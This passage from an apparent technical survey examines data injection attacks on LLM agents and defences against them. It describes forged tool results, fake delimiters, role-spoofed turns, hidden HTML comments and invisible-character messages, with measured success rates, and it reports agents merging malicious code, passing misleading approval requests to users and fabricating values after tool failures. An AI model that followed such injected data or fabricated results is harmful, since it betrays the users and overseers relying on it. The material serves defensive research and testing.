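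The same three coding agents also accepted a forged tool result. Here the user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change imitates a tool call followed by its result, which shows harmless code. The agent concludes that it has already read the code and merges the real change, which is malicious.

Asking the user for approval gave little protection. Claude in Chrome's permission prompt didn't show what it was going to click. Claude Code's approval request described the attacker's software package as the one the maintainer had suggested, because the deceived model had written the description.

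An attacker has to know the format of the agent's data, but that format is hard to keep secret. The researchers found some formats in open-source code and others in the output that agents display on the user's computer. They persuaded the model to reveal formats that exist only on a company's servers.

### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases to measure the weakness apart from any particular agent. Of these, 112 used JSON data such as emails, calendar events and GitHub comments, and 45 used lists of page elements. The model had to answer a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment, and the attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data. The six models tested, all from the second half of 2025, were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

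Attacks on JSON succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, depending on the model. Attacks on page elements succeeded in 33.3% to 100%, with both GPT models at 100%. Web agents generally don't escape anything in their lists of page elements, so the attacker could use the real delimiters. With inexact delimiters, the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell to between 20.0% and 53.3%.

A filter can delete delimiters from untrusted fields, but it has to delete a wide range of characters because so many can serve as delimiters. Such a filter reduced attack success to 3.0% or less on JSON and to 0–26.7% on page elements, but it also damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text that the models needed. On harmless cases, the models' accuracy fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3% for JSON and from at least 97.8% to 67.2–80.6% for page elements.

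### Random suffixes

A developer can instead make the real structure hard to imitate. The JSON version of this defence adds a random six-character suffix to each field name and tells the model to trust only names that carry it. If the suffixes use lowercase letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so a blind guess will almost certainly be wrong. Attack success fell to 3.0% or less. Accuracy on harmless cases changed by less than one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models, but fell by about five points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and seven for Claude Opus 4.5.

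The software replaces each page element's number with a random code. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, already did this, and the "Buy Now" attack failed on it. The defence works only while the codes stay secret, as these success rates from Choi and colleagues show.

| Model | Numbers in order | Random codes, attacker guesses wrong | Random codes, attacker guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
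| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

For four of the models, the attack succeeded more often with a correct code than with plain numbers, possibly because a matching random code looks like strong evidence that an element is real. In the JSON tests, however, attacks with a correct guess succeeded at most 3.0% of the time, perhaps because the added instruction made the models pay more attention to the structure.

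The software should therefore generate new codes every time it reads a page and keep them out of anything an outsider can see, such as a comment that the agent posts. Even then, random codes don't reduce the capacity of the field, because all of the attacker's text still reaches the planner. They only make the planner less likely to misread that text in one particular way.

### Results with a complete agent

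Choi and colleagues also tested whole agents, all using GPT-5.2, on 96 AgentDojo tasks. They wrote 108 data injection attacks and compared them with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. Without added defences, instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injection 49.1%. Training models to resist injected commands seems to have worked well but done little against forged data.

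| Added defence | Data injection success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

The gap between random suffixes and Progent is only seven of the 108 attacks, so their order could easily change in another test. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks whether untrusted data determined which step the agent took, was the only defence to stop every attack, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence.

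Defences that look for suspicious text or actions did badly. A classifier trained to recognize injected instructions flagged none of the 108 attacks. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions suited the user's request, allowed 94 of the attacks and sent the other 14 to a human. It identified the injected data as the reason in only one of those 14. Most of the actions did suit the request, but they were based on injected data.

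CaMeL without its data tracking still let through 25.0% of attacks. The planner never received the raw text, but forged delimiters caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong values, which the planner then used. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this if the one that reads untrusted text also has to identify which parts are metadata.

Most of the attacks that still worked despite random suffixes added an item to a list. For example, a user asks for the total of all recent payments, and the description of one payment contains text that looks like another payment. The agent counts the fake payment despite its wrong suffix, because it adds up everything that resembles a payment and doesn't need to look for a field with a particular name. A question such as "Who sent this email?" is safer because the agent has to find one specific field, and the attacker can't reproduce its name.

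### Forged turns on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the models released in autumn 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns *role spoofing*, in which text inside a tool result imitates the markers between conversation turns so that the model treats it as a new request from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a model carried out a harmful task when the attack requested it and when the real user did. The comparison distinguishes a model that detects the forgery from one that would refuse the task anyway.

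Some of these tests used JSON tool results in which software had escaped every quotation mark and line break in the attack. GPT-5.4 carried out the task in 47.5% of attacked runs, compared with 57.5% when the real user asked for it. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 27.3% and 32.7%. Both models obeyed the forged user more than 80% as often as the real one. When the tool results were in YAML, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. A developer could therefore make an agent more vulnerable to this attack just by changing how its tools format their output.

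Models could in principle identify every turn correctly, because real turns are separated by special tokens that outsiders can't write. Edelman and colleagues found that models also rely on writing style and on text that resembles a turn marker. Training against one cue didn't protect against the other. After they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist messages that only sounded like a user, it attributed all such messages correctly but still misattributed every message that used forgeries of its own turn markers. A version trained on forged markers recognized them but misattributed every message that imitated a user's style.

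They had more success with detection. They trained a simple classifier to read from the model's internal activity which source the model had assigned to each passage. The software that runs the model has a record of the true source, so a mismatch reveals a forgery. In their tests, the classifier caught more than 99% of successful attacks without a false alarm. It can't detect a forged sender or payment inside a tool result, because the model correctly treats those as part of the result.

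Developers who host their own models can also control how forged markers are encoded. The server normally turns a marker into one reserved token, even if the marker came from a web page, but it can encode the same characters as ordinary text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that this lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four open model families. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only eight points, because the wording of the forged turn still led the model to treat it as a real one.

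The standard setting for this covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined 67 configurations and found that 33 did not declare the markers around tool results as special. Those 33 configurations are used by 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

Software can also add a header above each document that names its verified author. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) tested headers like this on ten models. In one example, the header attributes a memo to an unverified outsider, although the memo's text names the head of strategy as its author. The system prompt tells the model to believe only the header. Given such headers and a list of what the user may do, models refused most unauthorized requests, but they also failed to carry out 37% of authorized ones.

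### Hidden text and invisible characters

Text that people can't see is another channel. GitHub does not display HTML comments, which are notes in the source of a page or post, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, code changes and comments and found 43 attacks hidden in HTML comments. More than half targeted a project's own agents, and one in five named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied their targets.

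When the 43 attacks were replayed against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after software had removed the HTML comments. The search of issues and comments looked only for HTML comments, so it would have missed text hidden by other means.

Removing HTML comments also removes messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents, which made up two-thirds of the hidden messages to AI that Nakibly and Babo found. Using comments this way is risky anyway, because anyone who can comment can forge such a message, and 47 of the projects' messages, in ten projects, recorded an approval or a skipped check.

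Invisible characters can hide a message in almost any field. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that control layout or have no visible form. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 candidates and found 130 that stayed invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Each character chosen from those 130 can carry log₂ 130 ≈ 7.0 bits. If the mail tool accepted them, an attachment name with 20 visible characters could hide another 40 within the 60-character limit, for 281 more bits.

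*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models would follow an instruction, written in invisible characters within a trivia question, to give a different answer. With no hint and no tools, the models followed it at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, and so decode the characters, the rate was between 0% and 11%. When the system prompt also explained how to decode them, the rate reached 98% to 100% in the most susceptible combinations. An outsider usually can't write in the system prompt, so the low figures are more realistic for a stranger's email. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so these rates may not hold for later models.

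Deleting every invisible character would be simple but would break some legitimate text. Several Indian scripts need these characters to join letters correctly, and some emoji are made of smaller ones joined the same way. Graves recommends removing only the patterns that carry hidden messages, but such a filter can miss newly invented patterns.

### Emphasis and layout

Visible formatting, such as capital letters, bold type or an "important" label, can also influence a model by making one item stand out. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which adding an "important" tag to a tool's description made agents more likely to choose that tool and to follow instructions planted in it.

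Layout changes that carry no meaning also affect models' output. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which changing only a prompt's spacing, separators or capitalization moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The effect was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear.

Models differ in how format affects them, and the differences are hard to predict. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) presented the same electrical engineering problems in four formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was about three times as large in its worst format as in its best. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error varied much less and was largest in the format where Gemini's was smallest. In a larger comparison of 140,000 outputs from four models, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that sensitivity to format differed sharply between models.

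These experiments changed the format of a whole prompt, whereas an attacker usually controls the formatting of a few fields. They don't measure how much an attacker could influence an agent through those fields' formatting, but they are a good reason not to assume that formatting has no effect.

A field with fixed wording still has some capacity if its formatting can vary. Suppose the software accepts only the attachment name "invoice.pdf" but ignores capitalization when it checks. The name has ten letters, so a sender can write it in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which is 10 bits. Field order can also carry information. JSON allows fields in any order, so if an outsider can influence the order and the tool passes it on, a record with four fields has 24 usable orders, or 4.6 bits.

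### Rebuilding the record

Escaping, random suffixes and headers all leave the attacker's text in the context and rely on the model to interpret it correctly. A more dependable method uses ordinary software to read the structure and gives the planner a new record:

1. Parse the data outside the model. The parser works on the original data from the mail server or website, before any software has turned it into text for the model. It rejects invalid records, including any that use the same field name twice, because programs differ in which of the two values they keep.
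2. Rebuild the record from typed values. The software starts with an empty record and fills in only the fields the planner needs. Each value is a number in a set range, a date or an item from a fixed list. The software doesn't copy any text from the original, and it drops fields it doesn't recognize.
3. Render the record in one fixed format. The field names, their order, the spacing and the way of writing numbers are the same every time.

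In the mail example, each row would then contain a contact from the user's address book or "unknown", one of eight attachment types, a time and a length. None of these values can include a delimiter or a word that the attacker chose, so the attacker can't imitate another field or row. The formatting adds no capacity, because two messages with the same typed values produce the same text. An attacker who can use any contact's account has 5.67 + 3 + 16.4 + 13.3 ≈ 38.4 bits per message, compared with 687 at the start.

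The masking system of Nikolić and colleagues similarly replaces untrusted text on web pages with placeholders. If an agent has to see some of that text, the controller can still check its clicks. The planner would give both the number and the label of the button to click, and the controller would reject the click if they didn't match the real page. In the shopping attack, the planner would give the label "Read More", but the controller would find "Buy Now" under that number and reject the click. Requests for the user's approval should also take the button's label or the comment's author from the parsed data, so that a deceived model can't pass its mistake on to the user.

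Software should also do the counting and adding. A parser treats a fake payment inside a description as part of the description, so a program that totals the amounts won't count it. This closes the route by which fake list items got past random suffixes.

Some tasks, such as summarizing an email, need free text, so a quarantined model has to read the body. The controller should give it one body at a time, without the sender or date, and should not ask it who wrote the message. The controller can attach the real sender to the summary afterwards. A forged email inside the body can still distort the summary, but it can't change which sender the controller records.

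Comparing recorded contexts, as for the inventory, can also check this method. Messages that differ only in capitalization, spacing, field order or invisible characters should give the planner identical text, except for the arrival time and possibly the body length. The length may differ because software that counts characters will include invisible ones unless it removes them first.

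## Closing the channel in order, length, count and errors

An outsider can influence a planner without changing any word it reads. If two suppliers make identical offers, one must still be listed first, and a supplier who can choose when to send its offer may be able to choose its position. In the mail example, the attacker still controls where a row appears and how long its message is after each record is rebuilt. With other tools, an outsider may also control how many rows there are, whether a field is empty, and whether a call fails or runs late.

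### How much order matters

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect of list order using pairs of tools with identical descriptions. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call exactly one tool per request, and each called the first-listed tool about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. In less controlled tests with neutral descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 and four OpenAI models also preferred the first tool, by 60 to 100 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second by 59.

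The direction of position bias varies, so a developer can't neutralize untrusted items by listing them last. The direction can also change without notice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of a shopping page to the top row.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used longer lists. They built ten groups of five tools that do the same job, wrote 100 requests for each group and ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. Their measure of position bias is

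½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|,

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to position i. It is 0 if all positions do equally well and 0.8 if one position wins every time. The seven models scored between 0.17 (Qwen3 235B) and 0.50 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp). At 0.50, half of the choices would have to move to other positions to even out the shares.

Position matters most when nothing else distinguishes the options. Nano's 72-point gap in Wang's tests shrank to 47 points when the descriptions differed but were equally good, and to zero when only one tool covered the region or language that the task needed. Narrowing fields may therefore make position matter more, because replacing names with "unknown" and one of eight file types makes many rows look alike.

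The effect of order varies widely in other studies. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts, and found that order decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs, with a median of 40%. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten answers to dilemmas and found a negligible effect overall. At most about 16% of an answer's selections came when it was listed first, compared with an expected 10%. However, it pooled the models, so opposite preferences could have partly cancelled out. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, interprets a model's preferences on price or brand only after the model has passed a check for order sensitivity. Developers should run a similar check on their own planner, because newer models have overtaken most of those tested here.

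### Early replies and extra rows

Arrival time can matter more than position on a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents order from restaurants and hire contractors. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. But when businesses sent their offers one after another, every model favoured the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Some agents never waited for a second offer. A seller could therefore gain more by responding faster than by offering a better price.

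An outsider who can add rows can also make the planner choose badly among the legitimate ones. In the same market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small open models on lists of 5 to 160 options, one of them correct. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models' choices shifted towards the early options. Prompt length alone doesn't explain this, because adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options never changed accuracy by more than 8.5 points. An attacker who can add rows could therefore make the planner more likely to miss the right answer, even if it never picks an added row.

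The model can choose within small groups and then among the winners, or the software can shuffle the list several times and combine the answers. Each method recovered about 20 points with Llama-3.1-8B when the list had 160 options, but both need extra model calls.

### Missing values and error messages

An empty field can lead a planner to invent the missing value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then returned an unusable result. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for not answering. These are the rates of dishonest answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a typical system prompt.

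| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error status, after a server error or timeout | 0% |
| A success status, with no data | 8.1% |
| A success status, with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| A success status, with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| A success status, with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

A sanitizer that inserts a placeholder and reports success creates the situation in the last row. A tool should report explicitly that a value is unavailable. Requiring the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered also reduced dishonest answers across all types of failure, from 14.1% to 0.9%.

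Records should contain the same fields every time, with a fixed word such as "none" for anything absent. The absence still carries information. If senders could leave out the attachment in the mail example, the field would have nine values instead of eight, or 3.17 bits instead of 3.

The wording of an error is another channel. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected file. The reply "permission denied" reveals that the file exists, while "file not found" suggests that it doesn't, and a hijacked agent could email that fact to an attacker. The replies can also steer an agent that hasn't been hijacked, because outsiders who can add files to a shared folder can decide which reply the planner gets, and so what it tries next. Chinaei's defence records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it, since no one can see whether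 the model's reasoning depended on the refusal.

Replacing every error with one fixed reply, such as "the call failed", removes the wording but leaves 1 bit per call, because the reply still shows the planner whether the call succeeded. It also hides whether the cause was a mistyped address or an overloaded server, and so whether a retry would help. The software can handle temporary faults by retrying a fixed number of times before it reports a failure, and it can log the real error for the developer.

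*PerMIT* keeps untrusted values in a store that the planner can't read. If the store had a quota and the planner saw an error when the store was full, an attacker could trigger that error by sending enough data. The design's proof therefore assumes that no operation behaves differently depending on how full the store is.

### CaMeL's loop, exception and timing channels

CaMeL hides untrusted text from its planner, but the behavior of its programs can still depend on data. Researchers have described three resulting channels mainly as ways to leak secrets. An outsider can also use each one to steer the agent, but only under certain conditions.

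**Loop count.** *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a program that fetches a harmless page a number of times equal to a secret number. Anyone who can read the page's access log learns the secret. If an outsider sets the count, they can also use it to steer the agent. For example, if a program replies to every message that asks for a refund, someone who sends 500 such messages makes the agent send 500 replies, even though the program's text never changes.

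A cap on the loop limits both uses. With at most 20 repetitions, the count has 21 possible values, or 4.4 bits. Combining the repeated calls into one bulk request hides the count, because the log then contains a single call regardless of the number. But the bulk request can still send 500 emails, so it needs a cap too.

**Exceptions.** If a program stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition, whether its next request goes out reveals one bit. The error also steers the agent if the planner responds to it, as CaMeL's does. For example, a sender could make the first program fail by writing a malformed date, and the planner would write a new program based on the error message. Garby and colleagues point out that the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks data, so each new attempt starts out as trusted even though it depends on an earlier error. CaMeL censors the error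 messages to limit this, but this isn't a formal guarantee.

If every error message were identical and the software allowed ten attempts, the attacker could choose among at most 11 outcomes (success on one of the ten attempts, or no success), which is about 3.5 bits. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid the channel in their multi-agent version by never retrying, but this also gives up on tasks that a corrected program could have finished. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing exceptions with an explicit result marked as a success or an error, so the planner can write both branches in advance. An attacker can still select the error branch but can't cause the planner to write a new program.

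**Timing.** A program that waits for a secret number of seconds reveals the number to anyone timing it. This can steer an agent only if the agent can react to time. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter doesn't provide the clock function that its designers use in their timing example. *PerMIT* doesn't give its planner a clock either, and if a tool reads one, the reading goes into the hidden store. Timing can still affect a planner indirectly, for example when a slow website causes a timeout error or a fast seller's offer arrives first.

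Some timing channels leak information about an agent without adding anything to its context. *PolicySniff* studies one such channel, in which an observer's programs share a graphics processor with the agent's model. The observer can infer which policy the agent is working under by measuring their own programs.

CaMeL's strict mode addresses the loop and exception channels by also tracking untrusted conditions, but it more than halved task completion in tests by Choi and colleagues.

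### Comparing the treatments

Each treatment leaves the attacker some choice and takes something away from the agent.

| What varies | Treatment | What the attacker can still choose | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | sort by the displayed fields | nothing beyond those fields | arrival order |
| Number of items | show a page of fixed size | how many of its rows to fill | items that don't fit |
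| Text length | report one of three classes | the class, 1.6 bits per text | exact length |
| Errors | give one reply for all failures | whether the call fails, 1 bit | the reason |
| Timing | release items in batches | which batch an item joins | speed |

Zhao and colleagues propose similar treatments for data leaving an agent. Their system would send requests in fixed time windows and pad outputs to fixed-size blocks, which they expect to narrow such channels but not eliminate them. Padding works less well for incoming data, because it protects against an observer who sees only the size of a transmission, and a planner reads the contents. If the software pads a 20-row page with blank rows, the planner can count the blanks. A fixed page size therefore limits the number of items but doesn't hide it, unless there are always enough items to fill the page.

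Length classes need fixed boundaries. If the software labeled the longest third of messages "long", an attacker could send very long messages to push other people's messages into a lower class, which would change those people's rows.

Batching reduces the number of distinguishable times. With one batch an hour, a sender can choose among only 24 times of day, which can carry 4.6 bits instead of 16.4. If the agent reads its mail once a day and doesn't see the times, only the order within the batch remains. In a market like the simulated one, waiting until a deadline before showing the planner any offers would remove the advantage of replying first, as long as the software didn't then list the offers by arrival.

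### Sorting and shuffling the mail list

The mail agent's software now hides the arrival time and puts each body length into one of three fixed classes. The attacker doesn't control any contact's account, so the sender in a hostile row is always "unknown". With eight attachment types and three length classes, each hostile row has 1 × 8 × 3 = 24 possible forms.

If the list stays in arrival order, the three hostile rows can occupy any three of the 20 positions, which gives 1,140 combinations. The rows in those positions can take 24³ = 13,824 combinations of forms. The attacker can therefore select at most

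1,140 × 13,824 = 15,759,360 views,

or 23.9 bits. Order accounts for 10.2 of those bits, although the planner sees no times. An attacker would have to know when the other messages arrive to use all of them, but getting the top row in a list that starts with the newest message only requires sending late.

*Canonical sorting* keeps arrival order from carrying information. The software sorts the rows by what they display, for example by sender, then attachment type, then length class, so the same set of rows always appears in the same order. Only the forms of the three hostile rows can then vary. All three can be the same (24 ways), two can match (552 ways), or all can differ (2,024 ways), which gives 2,600 possible views, or 11.3 bits.

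The software must number the handles after sorting. If it numbers messages as they arrive, a sorted list that starts with "message 7" and "message 2" still reveals their original order, which brings back all 15,759,360 views. The software also needs a rule for ordering rows that look identical. The planner's view is the same whichever comes first, but "open message 4" may open the attacker's message or a client's. Ordering identical rows at random prevents the attacker from using timing to decide which message opens.

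An attacker can still aim for a favoured position when the rows are sorted. If archives come first among attachment types, attaching one moves a message up. The 2,600 views already include this choice, but a planner that prefers the top row could still be easy to exploit. Listing known contacts before "unknown" senders at least keeps the attacker from getting ahead of a contact.

Shuffling the rows afresh in each run makes all arrangements equally likely, whatever the arrival order, so the attacker can choose among at most 2,600 probability distributions. But when the random numbers are held fixed, the final order still depends on the arrival order. If the shuffle moves the third row to the top, a message that arrives third gets the top row, but the same message arriving fourth doesn't. As far as order is concerned, shuffling therefore satisfies the version of noninterference that compares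 probabilities, but not the version with fixed random numbers. Sorting the rows before shuffling them satisfies both, because the shuffle always starts from the same arrangement.

| Treatment | Views with the random numbers fixed | Distributions the attacker can select | Who gets the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 15,759,360 | 15,759,360 | the latest sender |
| Shuffle | 15,759,360 | 2,600 | each message, 1 time in 20 |
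| Sort | 2,600 | 2,600 | the message whose fields sort first |
| Sort, then shuffle | 2,600 | 2,600 | each message, 1 time in 20 |

The shuffle protects only if the attacker can't predict it, so the software shouldn't reuse a random seed or derive it from the messages. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. One of the three hostile messages gets the top row in 15% of runs, so an attacker who tries on ten days has an 80% chance of getting it at least once.

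Both treatments prevent the planner from finding the latest email by looking at the list. The controller can find it with ordinary code and return its handle, but the choice of handle again depends on arrival times, and choosing one of 20 messages carries up to 4.3 bits.

### If the attacker chooses how many messages to send

All these counts assume exactly three hostile messages. If the attacker can send anywhere from none to three, the sorted list has 1 + 24 + 300 + 2,600 = 2,925 possible views, or 11.5 bits, so varying the number of messages adds little.

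If the page shows the 20 newest messages and the attacker can send as many as they like, the number of possible views rises to about 1.76 trillion, or 40.7 bits, even with sorting. The attacker can also fill the whole page, so the planner never sees an urgent message from the user's employer.

Reserving 17 rows for known contacts and three for unknown senders brings the limit back to 2,925 views, however many messages the attacker sends. Contacts' messages then stay on the page, but an attacker who sends three messages just before the agent runs takes all three rows for unknown senders. Picking the three at random from the day's unknown senders would force the attacker to send many more messages to fill all three rows.

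## Testing how far a model is moved by what remains

The 2,600 views left in the mail example are an upper limit on the attacker's choice. A planner might react differently to each one or treat them all alike, and a developer has to run the planner to find out. Such tests can show that a field influences an agent, but showing that it has no influence is much harder.

### The paired-run test

A *paired-run test* runs an agent twice, changing one attacker-controlled field between runs, and compares the agent's actions. To test the attachment type in the mail example, the tester saves a complete list of 20 messages, changes the type in one hostile row from "PDF" to "archive", and gives the planner each version. The user's request, the model, its settings and the stored tool results stay the same.

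Changing one field can change others. The mail software sorts rows by what they display, so a new attachment type may also move the row. To measure what an attacker could achieve, the tester should let the software sort the list again. To find out whether the type or the position changed the model's behavior, the tester also needs a third version of the list, with the new type in the old position.

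The comparison should cover the tools the agent calls, their arguments and their order, as well as the agent's text. Two replies can differ in wording after identical actions, and a normal reply can follow a harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers had to cause a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the criteria for the reply. A tester who read only the replies could have missed many of these attacks.

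Two runs can also differ by chance, even with the same context. When the competition's organizers repeated successful attacks on the models they had originally worked against, many of the attacks failed. The tester therefore needs to run each version many times.

Suppose the agent opens the attacker's message first in 20 of 200 runs with "PDF" and in 34 of 200 with "archive". The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to almost 14 points. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. The tester would need nearly 15,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%.

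### What 300 unchanged pairs establish

Now suppose the tester runs 300 independent pairs and the agent's actions never differ. If a fraction p of all such pairs would differ, the chance of seeing no difference in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%. It applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. For example, if the tester used ordinary file types and mailboxes, the result doesn't cover unusual ones.

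The pairs must also be independent. Ten repeats on each of 30 mailboxes make 300 pairs, but if the effect depends mainly on the mailbox, they give little more information than 30 pairs would. The limit is then closer to 10%.

An attacker who searches for a better input isn't drawing at random, so the 1% limit doesn't apply to them. Suppose exactly one of the 2,600 views makes the planner open a malicious message. An attacker who finds that view can use it every time, while a tester who tries 300 different views at random has about an 88% chance of missing it.

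With so few views, the tester can try them all. If the planner is random, however, the 1% limit has to hold for all 2,600 views at once. That takes about 1,080 runs per view without a bad outcome, because 0.99¹⁰⁸⁰ is about 0.05/2,600. The total is 2.8 million runs, which cover only one arrangement of the other 17 messages.

It also matters why a test found few successes. Alpay and Alpay, who measure the difference in bad events between attacked and harmless runs, also record whether the attacker's forbidden text or action name was still visible to the model. If q is the share of runs in which it was, then

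risk = q × p(open) + (1 − q) × p(closed),

where p(open) and p(closed) are the chances of a bad event with the text visible and with it removed.

An attack's success rate alone doesn't show how well a defence would hold up against more effective wording. For example, two hypothetical defences could both have a measured success rate of 2%. The first removes the attacker's text in 95% of runs, and the model follows it in 40% of the rest. The second never removes the text, but the model follows it in only 2% of runs. If an attacker finds wording that the model always follows, the success rate rises to 5% with the first defence and 100% with the second, assuming the attacker can't choose which runs the first one misses.

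### Geometric Information Flow

Paired runs show that a field matters, but they take a lot of compute when a context has hundreds of fields. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), the method that Štorek and colleagues used in the job-applicant example, ranks the parts of a prompt by their influence on a chosen piece of output.

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let U be a small random change, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one passage, and let Y be the next token the model produces. GIF is based on the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero if the change has no effect on the token.

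Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation that has a formula:

GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ).

Each λᵢ measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond when the passage's embeddings move in one direction. If only one direction matters and τλ = 3, the flow is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

The method is *locally sound*, which means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

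where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For sufficiently small changes around one fixed prompt, GIF therefore doesn't understate the flow by more than this vanishing error. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that the model responds almost linearly to such changes.

This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who replaces whole words. Suppose a planner ignores every attachment type except "archive". Small changes around "PDF" might barely affect its output, which gives a score near zero, but replacing "PDF" with "archive" changes what the planner does. GIF scores only text present in the prompt, so it can't score the order of rows or a field the sender left out.

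The software estimates the influence scores from a few random probes. In a test on 150 output tokens, even one probe ranked the input tokens almost the same way as the exact calculation, with a correlation of 0.96. The sizes of the scores, in bits, were less accurate than the ranking, with a relative error of about 36% even at the most precise setting.

Štorek and colleagues tested these rankings on six open models by measuring how well GIF separated runs in which an attack succeeded from runs in which none did. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 highest-ranked tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo and 0.92 on MSB, a benchmark of attacks through MCP tools. A method based on attention, the model's internal weighting of earlier tokens, scored 0.84 and 0.76, although it did better than GIF on AgentDojo for one model. The scoring relied on knowing which tokens belonged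 to the attack, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

A more practical version passes the one to three most influential passages to a judge model, which allows or blocks the action. The judge was 0.97 to 1.22 times as accurate as when it read the whole transcript. With one passage, it used about a third as many tokens on these two benchmarks.

GIF needs access to a model's internals, which hosted models don't provide. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could stand in for one with 120 billion, with almost no loss in detection. That result supports using a small model to find suspicious passages, but it doesn't extend the soundness proof to the larger model.

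In one AgentDojo run, an injected instruction told the agent to send the text of an email to an outside address. The agent wrote to that address but sent different text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injection. A simple success rate doesn't record that the attacker had changed the recipient.

### Tracing influence through paraphrase and memory

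An attacker's text can influence an agent's action long after the agent read it, even if the text has since been reworded. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for finding such influence in the logs of finished runs. The developer lists the tools that bring in untrusted data and those that could do harm. NeuroTaint then tries to trace each potentially harmful call back to an untrusted source.

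It first compares text in four ways:

1. It adds a unique code to incoming text and looks for the code in later tool calls.
2. It looks for copied fragments.
3. It compares meanings, using a model that gives similar scores to sentences that mean similar things.
4. It splits long documents into pieces and compares each one, since one malicious paragraph may have little effect on the score of a whole page.

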